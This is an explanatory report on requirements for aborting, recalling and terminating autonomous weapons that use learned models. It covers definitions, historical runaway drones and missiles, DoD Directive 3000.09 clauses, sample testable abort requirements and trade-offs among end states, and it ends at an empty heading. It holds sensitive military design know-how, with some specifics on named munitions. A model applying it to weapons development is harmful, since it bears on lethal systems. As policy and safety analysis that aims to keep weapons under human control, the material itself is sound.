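# Abort and recall requirements for autonomous weapons that use learned models

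## What it means to abort or recall a weapon

Aborting an attack means stopping it after the weapon has left its launcher but before it takes effect. Recalling a weapon means bringing it back, or sending it to a holding point, in a condition to be used again. Both ideas predate computers in weapons. Air forces have long been able to turn bombers around in flight, and test ranges destroy missiles that stray towards a town. Abort and recall have become a concern again with autonomous weapons, which, in the US definition, can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. If nobody has to approve the strike itself, the ability to call it off may be the last control people have over it. Some of the software that steers these weapons is now trained on data instead of built from rules written by engineers, so anyone who buys or approves one has to ask whether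 a stop order would still work.

The military uses the word "abort" loosely. The US Department of Defense dictionary *JP 1-02* (2009) defined it as ending a mission, at any point after it starts and before it is complete, for any reason other than enemy action. That definition covers a pilot who turns back with engine trouble before releasing a weapon. For a released weapon, the definition needs to start later, at release, and allow for more ways to abort, including a radio order, a timer and an interceptor.

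### The terms on one example

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The Mini Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), homes in on the signals of air-defence radars and also carries a camera. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists a weight of 50 kg, a 7 kg warhead, a flight time of one hour and a speed of 200 knots. Suppose a crew sends one to attack a radar on a hilltop and, as the dive begins, the operator sees a school bus pull up beside the antenna.

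The operator can **abort**, which makes the munition break off, climb and circle again. IAI advertises this as "abort and re-attack", and Janes, the defence publisher, quotes the company's promise of "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". Both descriptions come from the manufacturer, and there is a physical limit to how late an abort can work, because at 200 knots the munition covers its last hundred metres in about a second. An abort of this kind also leaves a live weapon overhead, which the crew may want if the bus drives off but will not want if the radar turns out to belong to an airport.

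A **recall** would bring the munition back to the crew or to a holding point. Some loitering munitions can land if they have found no target and still have fuel. IAI does not list landing among the Mini Harpy's capabilities, so a recall may only send it back to a safe place to circle while its battery runs down.

**Termination** is an irreversible abort that ends the vehicle's ability to fly, for example by cutting the engine and moving the control surfaces to their limits so that the aircraft tumbles. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319-25, 2025), the common standard of the main US test ranges, requires termination to be irrevocable once it starts. The Council treats bringing a vehicle home as a separate matter. A range's wider safety system may include a way to command the vehicle into a "recovery mode", but the termination equipment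 only ends the flight.

**Disarming** makes the warhead safe without changing the weapon's flight. A weapon normally carries a safe-and-arm device, which is a mechanical barrier in the chain of explosives or a gap in the firing circuit, and disarming restores that barrier or gap. A disarmed Mini Harpy would still arrive, but without exploding. At 50 kilograms and 200 knots, it would carry about as much energy as a one-tonne car at a little over 80 km/h, so it could still injure or kill the people in the bus.

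**Deactivation** makes a munition permanently inoperable, which matters most once the munition is on the ground. Landmine law has the most exact terms for this. *Amended Protocol II*, a treaty on mines and booby-traps, distinguishes between a mechanism that automatically destroys the munition, one that makes it inoperable, and "self-deactivating", in which a component such as a battery runs out permanently. An electric aircraft like the Mini Harpy comes down when its battery runs out, but its warhead is deactivated only if the fuze cannot fire without that battery.

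The operator in the example therefore needs a more specific outcome in mind than "stop". Engineers call the condition the weapon must reach after an abort its **end state**: destroyed, disarmed, diverted, holding or returned.

### Command, built-in limit, outside force

The most familiar way to stop a released weapon is to send it a command, which works only if the weapon is able to receive it. This can differ between configurations of the same airframe. On its product page, IAI offers the Mini Harpy with a "man in the loop" or, as an option, in fully autonomous operation. A judgement about whether people can abort an attack therefore has to concern a particular configuration rather than every weapon sold under the same name.

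Other weapons depend on built-in limits. The Mini Harpy's older and larger relative, the Harpy, has two. According to *以色列海軍之研究*, a Chinese-language study of the Israeli navy, the Harpy suspends its attack and goes back to circling if the enemy switches the target radar off. If no radar comes on again, it flies to a set area before its fuel runs out and destroys itself there, so that the enemy cannot use it. Both limits work without a message from anyone, but they don't help with the school bus, because a built-in limit covers only conditions that the designers foresaw and the weapon can sense. IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025) presents the current version as "fire and forget" and fully autonomous. A crew that uses it that way has only built-in limits to rely on after launch.

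Designers can also make a system abort without a command. In a *fail-safe* design, a defined fault, such as loss of the radio signal or power, triggers the safe end state. In an autonomous flight termination system, an onboard computer applies fixed rules to tracking data to determine when to end the flight.

The remaining way to stop the weapon is from outside, with a fighter, a surface-to-air missile or a collision. This doesn't depend on the weapon's own systems, so it can still work when everything on board has failed. But it requires an interceptor in the right place, a clear shot and somewhere harmless for the debris to fall, and the people who specify the weapon control none of these.

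### The chain behind a commanded abort

A commanded abort requires six steps. In the hilltop example, someone must first notice the bus, which requires a camera picture and an operator watching it. Someone with authority must decide to stop the attack, and someone must send the order. The munition must receive the order, perhaps from 100 km away and through jamming. It must then accept the order after *authentication*, which checks that the order comes from an authorized sender and that nobody has altered it or replayed an old one. Finally, the munition must act on the order by pulling out of the dive or opening the firing circuit.

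NASA's Space Shuttle is a simple example of the later links. Each of its solid rocket boosters carried explosive charges to destroy it if it went off course. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes the procedure. Ground commands armed the safe-and-arm device about five minutes before ignition. In an emergency, the range safety officer would send "arm" several times, pause for one second, and then send "fire" several times or until the charge worked. A capacitor discharged into a detonator, and the detonation ran along a fuse to a shaped charge that cut the motor case open along 70 percent of its length. Repeating the commands guards against a lost signal, and requiring "arm" before "fire" makes it less likely that a single stray signal sets off the charge.

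The abort works only if all six links work. If each link works 99 times in 100 and they fail independently, the abort works about 94 times in 100. A *missed abort* occurs when a genuine abort command or condition does not stop the weapon. A *false abort* occurs when a fault or an enemy stops the weapon when nobody with the authority to stop it wanted it stopped. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, a receiver that accepts abort orders more readily misses fewer genuine ones but is easier for a fault or an enemy to trigger.

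### Two runaways in 1956

Test ranges launch unproven vehicles near towns and shipping lanes. Their safety officers prefer termination to recall because they care much more about where a vehicle comes down than about saving it. Two American flights in 1956 show what happens when termination is missing or fails.

On 16 August the US Navy launched an F6F-5K Hellcat, a wartime fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. The ground crew had checked the radio controls before take-off, according to *The Battle of Palmdale*, a page by the aircraft-wreck researchers The X-Hunters. Once airborne, the drone did not respond to the controls. It turned away from the Pacific and towards Los Angeles. The Air Force sent up two F-89 Scorpion interceptors, which followed it until it was over thinly populated country.

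According to the aviation historian Peter Merlin in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, the automatic fire control would not release the rockets while the jets were turning. The crews switched to manual fire, but the Air Force had removed the gun sights as unnecessary. The two jets fired 208 rockets in three passes and missed with all of them. The rockets were supposed to disarm themselves as they slowed down after a miss, but some exploded in and around the town of Palmdale, and fragments tore through houses and a moving car. The largest of the brush fires burned about 350 acres. The Hellcat flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in an open field. An account in Cougar News by the president of the local historical society reports no injuries. It gives the possible cause of the loss of control as a failed ground transmitter or a broken receiver in the aircraft, either of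 which would have prevented the Hellcat from receiving commands.

The second runaway did carry termination equipment. It was a Snark, a 48,000-pound intercontinental cruise missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead, and it took off from Cape Canaveral on 5 December 1956 to fly towards Puerto Rico and back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) reconstructs the flight. The missile drifted eight miles to the right for every hundred it flew, then stopped responding to steering commands. The safety officer at a tracking station in the Bahamas was ordered to destroy it and sent the signal, but nothing happened. Attempts from stations further down the island chain also failed. Fighters from Puerto Rico took off too late to catch it. Radar last showed the Snark off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon.

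In this case, people noticed the problem, decided to destroy the missile and sent the destruct command, but the missile did not respond. The destruct system had an emergency battery, but the Air Force's analysis found that switching to it required power from the Snark's main electrical supply, whose voltage had dropped too low. Later Snarks had a second power bus.

The missile's crash site is still uncertain. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* says a Brazilian farmer found it in 1982. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the farmer's find as one of several reports and notes that another supposed site, in the state of Maranhão, is about 350 miles beyond the missile's estimated range.

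Today's range rules address both failures. The Range Commanders Council now requires aircraft converted into targets to have a termination system independent of the ordinary control link. It also requires a dedicated power source for each redundant half of a termination system. These rules can't be credited simply to the two flights, though, since a Snark of 1956 already had a destruct system.

The Snark programme also shows that a recall demands much more than a termination. Northrop built early test versions of the missile to land and fly again. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the company launched 11 of them in 1954 and 1955 and recovered none. A returning vehicle needs working engines, guidance and landing gear when something may already have gone wrong. Airmen of the period had the flexibility to recall their bombers, and Air University lists the lack of it among the main drawbacks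 of the cruise missile.

### What a learned policy is

Radios and power supplies caused both runaways, and an engineer can draw those parts on one sheet. A weapon with a learned policy adds a different kind of part. In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is whatever turns a controller's inputs into its next action. A thermostat's policy can be a single written rule, such as switching on the heating below 19 degrees. A *learned* policy comes from training. Engineers set up a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers step by step until the outputs score well. The score may measure how closely the network copies recorded flights by human pilots, or how often it reaches its goal in a simulator. The finished network can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but for the same reason it contains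 no line that an engineer can read as "if the order to abort arrives, break off".

Target recognition is harder to inspect when a weapon uses a learned model. *以色列海軍之研究* describes how the older Harpy compares a radar signal with a stored library of signal characteristics, which an inspector can check entry by entry. A network that recognises launchers in camera images has only its trained numbers, so inspectors have to judge it mostly by its behaviour in tests.

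Few weapons would use learned models for every function. Learned models suit tasks that are hard to write rules for: perception (detecting objects in sensor data), target recognition, navigation (for instance, matching the ground below to a map when satellite signals fail) and manoeuvre (moment-to-moment flying). The fuze, command receiver and arming device usually remain conventional hardware with simple logic, because each has a narrow job and engineers can test nearly every state it can be in.

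That division affects whether an abort depends on the learned policy. For test vehicles, the Range Commanders Council prescribes a design in which the terminate signal goes straight from the receiver to the termination system's arming devices, unless a range approves another design. A learned policy elsewhere on board is then not involved. After an order to break off, hold or return, however, the aircraft must keep flying, and it may be flown by the same policy whose behaviour prompted the order.

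### The order of the work

Anyone writing an abort requirement, or judging whether a weapon meets one, can work through the choices in roughly the order in which they constrain each other. US policy, chiefly DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, comes first because it sets the minimum requirements for a US programme. The weapon's end state after an abort comes next, because a weapon that must fall into the sea needs different equipment from one that must return. The designer then builds the termination system and ensures that only authorised people can trigger it.

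The designer must next decide what the weapon does when no message arrives. Nuclear forces settled this with positive control, under which a bomber goes no further without an authenticated order. These parts must be in place before it makes sense to ask how to keep a learned policy from blocking them, and whether people can notice a problem, make a decision and send the order in the seconds available, for one weapon or for a hundred. Tests and analysis then have to show that the whole chain works. The last step is to check the system against international law and the rules that states are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

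## Start from what US policy requires

The Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and binds everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses these weapons. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. Its main aim is to make *unintended engagements* rarer and less harmful. The term covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Several clauses bear on stopping a weapon after release, but none is specific enough for an engineer to test a weapon against.

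### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous weapons, which are designed to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given type.

The Mini Harpy from the hilltop example is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one radar for it, and autonomous if it searches an area for any radar of a certain type. A munition that offers both modes needs approval as an autonomous weapon.

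A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if its operators can't stop it after launch. The category includes "fire and forget" homing missiles, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. Such a missile may be unable to receive commands after launch.

The directive also excludes some weapons and vehicles altogether:

- Mines and unexploded ordnance are outside it, although a mine can attack without any operator.
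- Unarmed platforms are outside it, so a scout drone flown by a learned policy comes under the directive only if someone arms it.
- Munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire or laser, are outside it. With these, the operator can often steer the weapon away.
- Unguided munitions and cyber capabilities are outside it too.

### The clauses that bear on an abort

The most direct requirement is in paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), which calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement" or obtain more operator input before continuing. "Terminate" here means ending the attack by any means, so it is an abort. It doesn't require ending the weapon's flight, as the term does on a test range.

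This clause describes limits built into the weapon. A munition that has circled for longer than its crew intended, or has drifted out of its area, must break off the attack or request operator input. The school bus on the hilltop triggers neither limit, because the munition is on time, inside its area and diving at the right radar. The clause also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a commander could make the absence of civilians one of them, but the munition would then have to recognise a bus to comply.

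The designer may have the weapon either break off the engagement or request input from the operator. Requests work only while the radio link is up, so a weapon that relies on them also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

Paragraph 1.2.a(3)(c) requires clear procedures for trained operators "to activate and deactivate system functions", but it does not specify when these procedures must work. A switch on the launcher could satisfy the wording even if the crew had no control after launch. "Deactivate" here means only switching a function off, which differs from its meaning in landmine law. The same paragraph requires transparent feedback on the system's status, which an operator needs to tell whether an abort has taken effect.

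Paragraph 1.2.a(2) requires appropriate system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. The appropriate level depends on how much harm an unintended engagement or interference by unauthorised people could do. This matters for aborts because an enemy who could forge an abort order might bring down a whole salvo.

The *Governable* principle in paragraph 1.2.f(5), one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, is the clause closest to a general duty to build in an abort. Designers must give AI capabilities "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This would apply to a learned policy that steers a weapon. But "deployed systems" could mean either a munition in flight or a type of munition in service. If it means a type, the department could comply by suspending its use after an accident. The directive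 assigns the offices of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements".

### Jamming counts as a failure

The directive defines a class of autonomous weapon, the *operator-supervised autonomous weapon*, whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including in "the event of a weapon system failure". It does not require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can stop it.

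The definition of *failure* includes malfunctions, coding errors and human error, as well as deliberate enemy actions such as jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attacks. Operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon during a failure, so they must be able to stop it during jamming. Under a literal reading of the two definitions, a weapon that operators can stop only over one jammable radio link does not qualify as operator-supervised.

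A designer could add a second link that is harder to jam, or make the weapon break off its attack when it loses the signal. The second option limits the damage, but a strict reviewer might not accept it as supervision because no operator intervenes.

The standard is looser in other respects. The directive does not quantify "unacceptable" damage. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not "never engaging targets". A programme manager can therefore object to an abort system that stops too many weapons needlessly. The directive does not specify how to weigh the danger to bystanders from missed aborts against the missions lost to false aborts.

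### What senior officials check

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, so the abort function should be in the design by then.

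Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Supervision by an operator exempts only certain defensive weapons that attack equipment and not people, such as a gun that shoots down missiles coming at a crewed ship or a system that protects a deployed drone. An autonomous weapon for attacking targets on land needs the review whether or not an operator supervises it, and the officials may approve it without supervision.

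Before development, the officials verify that the weapon is designed to complete an engagement within its set time and area, and to end the engagement or ask an operator if it can't. They also verify that the design and the plans for its use account for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they check for clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions, tests under realistic conditions that include enemy action, and monitoring for changes that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

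The item about ending the engagement appears only on the development list. The fielding list does not specifically require proof that the weapon broke off an engagement in a test, although the general testing rules in Section 3 of the directive still apply. An evaluator who wants that proof should request it explicitly.

A weapon with a learned policy may also need a new review after retraining. The directive requires one if a change makes the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or environment differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. It has no measure of how much a neural network may change before the difference is substantial.

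Under paragraph 4.2, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The policy on design and testing in paragraph 1.2.a still applies to a weapon with a waiver, but the three officials no longer have to check that it complies.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The publication inferred that either no programme had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process or would do so (DefenseScoop, 2023), so there is no public example of an abort design that passed.

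### Turning the clauses into testable requirements

The directive contains no reliability figure for an abort or anything else. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It doesn't require a radio link for aborting or specify the end state after an abort.

The requirements below are for a munition whose operator can intervene, such as the Mini Harpy. Words in quotation marks come from the directive. An engineer has to add everything else, and the numbers are only examples.

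1. **Time and area.** The munition attacks only "within a timeframe and geographic area" that the crew enters before launch. If it reaches either limit, it will "terminate the engagement" within two seconds and fly to a holding point. If it asks for "additional operator input" and receives no authenticated answer within ten seconds, it also breaks off.
2. **Commanded abort.** Operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" from release until three seconds before impact, when the munition is about 300 metres from the target. Tests show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 aborts in 100 succeed.
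3. **Abort during a failure.** The abort also works "in the event of a weapon system failure". Testers jam the main radio link, cut the main power supply and freeze the flight computer, first separately and then in combination.
4. **Misbehaving policy.** The crew can "disengage or deactivate" the munition when the learned policy is the part that has gone wrong. Testers replace the policy's outputs with deliberately bad ones and then send the abort.
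5. **Interference.** The design resists "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The munition rejects every forged, altered or replayed order in an agreed set of attacks, and no more than one flight in 1,000 ends in a false abort.
6. **Feedback.** The operator's display gives "transparent feedback on system status". Within one second of an order it shows whether the munition has accepted it, and it later shows whether the munition has reached its end state.

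A contractor could most easily dispute the requirement for a commanded abort, because its wording comes from Directive 3000.09's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, and the directive does not require an attack weapon to be operator-supervised. A programme office that wants a commanded abort should therefore write it into the contract rather than rely on a general reference to the directive.

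### What changed from the 2012 version

The first version was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It already required weapons to end an engagement or consult an operator if they could not finish in time. The main differences that affect aborts are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons behave as required | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
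| Lost communications | Unless senior officials approve the design, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not choose new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Principles for AI | None | Five, including Governable |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The rule on lost communications was the only one in either version that covered what a weapon must do when it loses its operator's signal. Under it, an armed drone that lost contact could continue against a target that an operator had already selected, but could not pick another unless three senior officials had approved the design. The 2023 text has much the same effect, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and would normally need the senior review. But the 2023 text no longer contains the explicit design rule, which an engineer could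 have copied into a specification.

The change to the waiver also has a limited effect, because another paragraph of the 2023 directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires a legal review of every weapon. A waiver does, however, remove the senior officials' check that the review took place. Congress has since legislated on waivers in Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the section amends an earlier reporting provision to cover legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

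### Criticism and defence

Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, credited the new version with additional design constraints and review requirements. It objected to other amendments, especially those to definitions and terms. One amendment replaced "human operator" with "operator" throughout, which matters less than it may seem because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

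The groups' larger disagreement is with the directive's approach. They favour a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and require such control over all others. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets no such minimum. Commanders can meet that standard by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, even if they have no way to intervene afterwards.

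Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the update, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and was "not a major policy change". Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Defense Department news story, also describes the core of the policy as unchanged and attributes the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department and the security environment. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, calls the update the first major one to the policy since 2012 in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated edition from the think tank CNAS.

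A former official whose office rewrote the directive defended it in the online magazine War on the Rocks. The former official wrote that advocacy groups had taken the 2012 text as a sign that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons. The clearer 2023 text was meant to correct both misreadings. The former official also argued that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare can cut the link to remotely piloted ones.

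That argument is sound but incomplete. The jamming that makes autonomy attractive can also block an order to stop, which makes it the hardest case for an abort. Critics and defenders agree more about what the directive requires than their tone suggests. Both treat it as a set of conditions for building autonomous weapons, and a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may be able to meet them.

### Where US policy stood in December 2026

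On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the 2023 directive. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to work from. The memorandum also requires a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Because the text may now change more often, a contract should cite the version by date.

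Two requirements in the memorandum already affect aborts. First, AI systems for national security must be "controllable", meaning people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An abort would count as corrective action, but a software update the following week might too. Second, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, so a manufacturer should not keep a working abort key for weapons it has delivered. The second requirement came after a dispute over contract terms in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures.

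The new version may also change which systems count as weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants to treat the whole software chain behind a strike as a weapon system. An abort requirement would then have to cover more than the munition, because stopping one munition does not stop the software from assigning the same target to another.

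#### The Senate's draft

Congress may go further than the Pentagon has. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and to include methods for "intervention or termination". It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

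The language largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep human authority over lethal force.

These provisions are not binding unless they become law. If they do, the commanded abort in the list above would be required whether or not a weapon is classified as operator-supervised. An engineer would still have to specify a safe end state for when the link to the operator fails, because a fail-safe that hands control to a person cannot work without that link.

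#### New organisations and targeting doctrine

The Pentagon is also changing who buys and runs these weapons. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

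The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if legislation did not pass.

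The directive gives neither the new manager nor the new command a role in approving weapons. Under the plan, the command would have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own systems. Currently, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must design weapons for human judgment, test them and arrange legal reviews. Unless the next version of the directive adds the new command to that list, it may be unclear who has to show that a weapon the command buys can be stopped.

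US targeting doctrine may also be changing. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western press reports, describes a revised US doctrine on selecting targets. It reports that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine allows for a later shift to systems in which AI initiates them "under human control". A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the revision resulted from years of study. Because the account is second-hand and partisan, it is weak evidence of the doctrine's exact wording. If the shift happens, a person who no longer starts an attack would control it mainly by being able to stop it.

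## Choose the state the weapon must end in

If a specification requires only that a weapon can abort, a contractor could meet it with a weapon that blows itself up in mid-air or one that drops into a field with a live warhead. Directive 3000.09 leaves the choice of end state to the programme. That choice determines much of the equipment, because each end state depends on different parts of the vehicle still working. For an aircraft or missile, the options compare as follows.

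| End state | What must still work | Harm left behind | Can the crew undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed in the air | Power, a receiver or onboard trigger, a destruct charge | Falling debris, burning fuel | No |
| Crashed unpowered | Power, a receiver or trigger, an engine cut-off, usually the control-surface actuators | Impact, fire, perhaps a live warhead, wreckage an enemy can study | No |
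| Disarmed | Power, a receiver or trigger, the safe-and-arm device | Impact at full speed, unexploded ordnance | Depends on the device |
| Diverted to a safe impact point | Engine, fuel, navigation, flight control, a usable route | An explosion or impact at the chosen place | Until the final dive |
| Holding | Engine, fuel, navigation, flight control, a link for the next order | A live weapon overhead until the fuel runs low | Yes |
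| Returned | Everything holding needs, plus fuel for the way back, a clear route and a place to land | Danger at the landing site if the warhead is armed | Yes, while fuel lasts |

A requirement can combine several of these. A munition that has to crash, for example, should normally disarm first.

### Destroying, crashing and disarming

The Range Commanders Council requires termination to be irrevocable and the debris to miss every protected area even in the worst wind. The method depends on the propulsion. For a solid-fuel rocket, the system must break open the motor to release the pressure without detonating the propellant. For liquid fuel, it must disperse the propellant, for instance by rupturing the tank. A range can accept an engine shutdown or a parachute instead if the vehicle can hit the ground intact without too much risk.

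For aircraft, the Council suggests that moving the control surfaces to upset the flight may be better than using explosives. The aircraft must then be unable to glide or to *autorotate*, as a helicopter does when air flowing up through its rotor slows its fall. This method needs no extra explosive charge, and the wreck comes down mostly in one place.

A crash is tolerable on a test range because the ground is cleared first. An army can't evacuate a town it is fighting over, so a requirement for combat has to specify where a crash is acceptable, such as in the sea or on open ground away from houses. Civil drone rules also cover the impact. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* describes a European standard for ending a drone's flight, with test methods and pass criteria for the aircraft's descent and for reducing the effects of hitting the ground.

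An enemy can also recover a vehicle that crashes. In July 2016 the US Air Force announced that it had lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, on a combat mission over northern Syria. The drone crashed, and coalition aircraft destroyed it to keep the enemy from taking it, according to *Air Force MQ-9 Reaper Drone Crashed in Syria* (2016). An onboard destruct charge can destroy the vehicle when no friendly aircraft is nearby, but it scatters debris over a wider area.

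A disarmed weapon still comes down, leaving an unexploded warhead where it lands. Bomb-disposal teams have to clear it, and an enemy who gets there first can reuse the explosive. If a motor moves the barrier in the safe-and-arm device, a second order can move it back and re-arm the weapon, which suits a munition that may get another target. A device that permanently cuts the firing circuit is safer once the munition is on the ground.

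### Why a recall needs termination behind it

A successful recall saves an expensive vehicle and harms nobody, but it requires nearly everything on board to work. A vehicle can end its flight with little more than power, a receiver and an actuator, such as a fuel shutoff valve. To return, it also needs a running engine, sensors that measure its position and attitude, a computer that turns those measurements into steering, and control surfaces that respond. The route back must be free of hills, other aircraft and air defences.

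The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) uses accident data and hazard analyses to list causes of uncontrolled flight. They include fuel starvation, a stuck servo (the motor that moves a control surface), and failure of the navigation system, autopilot or generator. Any of these can prevent a return, but most would not affect a termination system with its own battery and receiver. A stuck servo could affect it if termination relied on the surface that the servo moves.

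Many drones carry a "fly home" routine, software that brings the aircraft back when it loses its radio link. The supplement to the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) lists a planning error in this routine as one way a drone that is still under control can fly into the ground. *Range Safety Criteria* therefore treats the routine as a safeguard that the drone's owner must prove reliable, and the owner must also analyse the software for hazards. For flights outside restricted airspace, the Council also suggests verifying that the trip home won't increase the risk to other aircraft or to people on the ground.

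Such a routine failed near Washington on 2 August 2010. US Navy operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after take-off. It should have returned to base, but FlightGlobal reports that it flew 32 km in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman told CBS News (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*) that it was about 40 miles from Washington. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Fire Scout's engine and controls still worked, but the software that had to carry out the recall did not.

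A learned policy can make this dependence worse, because the network that steers the drone home may be the one whose behaviour prompted the recall. A separate conventional autopilot for the return flight would help, but it would still share the engine, control surfaces and probably the sensors with the policy, and a faulty sensor may have caused the policy's error.

A recall needs a termination system behind it in case the vehicle doesn't turn round or strays on the way back. Crews have had to improvise ways to end a flight. Shephard Media's *USN grounds Fire Scout* reports that a Fire Scout from the frigate USS Simpson ended in the sea after it could not return from a surveillance mission in West Africa. In September 2009 a Reaper stopped responding over Afghanistan and headed for the border. A manned aircraft had to bring it down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*.

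A backup helps less the more parts it shares with the recall system. Suppose a recall fails once in 20 attempts and the backup, termination, fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 20,000 attempts. But if both rely on one battery that is dead in one attempt out of 2,000, they fail together at least ten times as often.

A termination system also adds a way to lose a healthy drone by mistake, so the owner of an expensive one may resist it. A requirement can reduce this risk by defining when a recall has failed. For example, the operator might terminate the drone only if it hasn't turned within 20 seconds or has left an agreed corridor.

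### What fielded weapons can do

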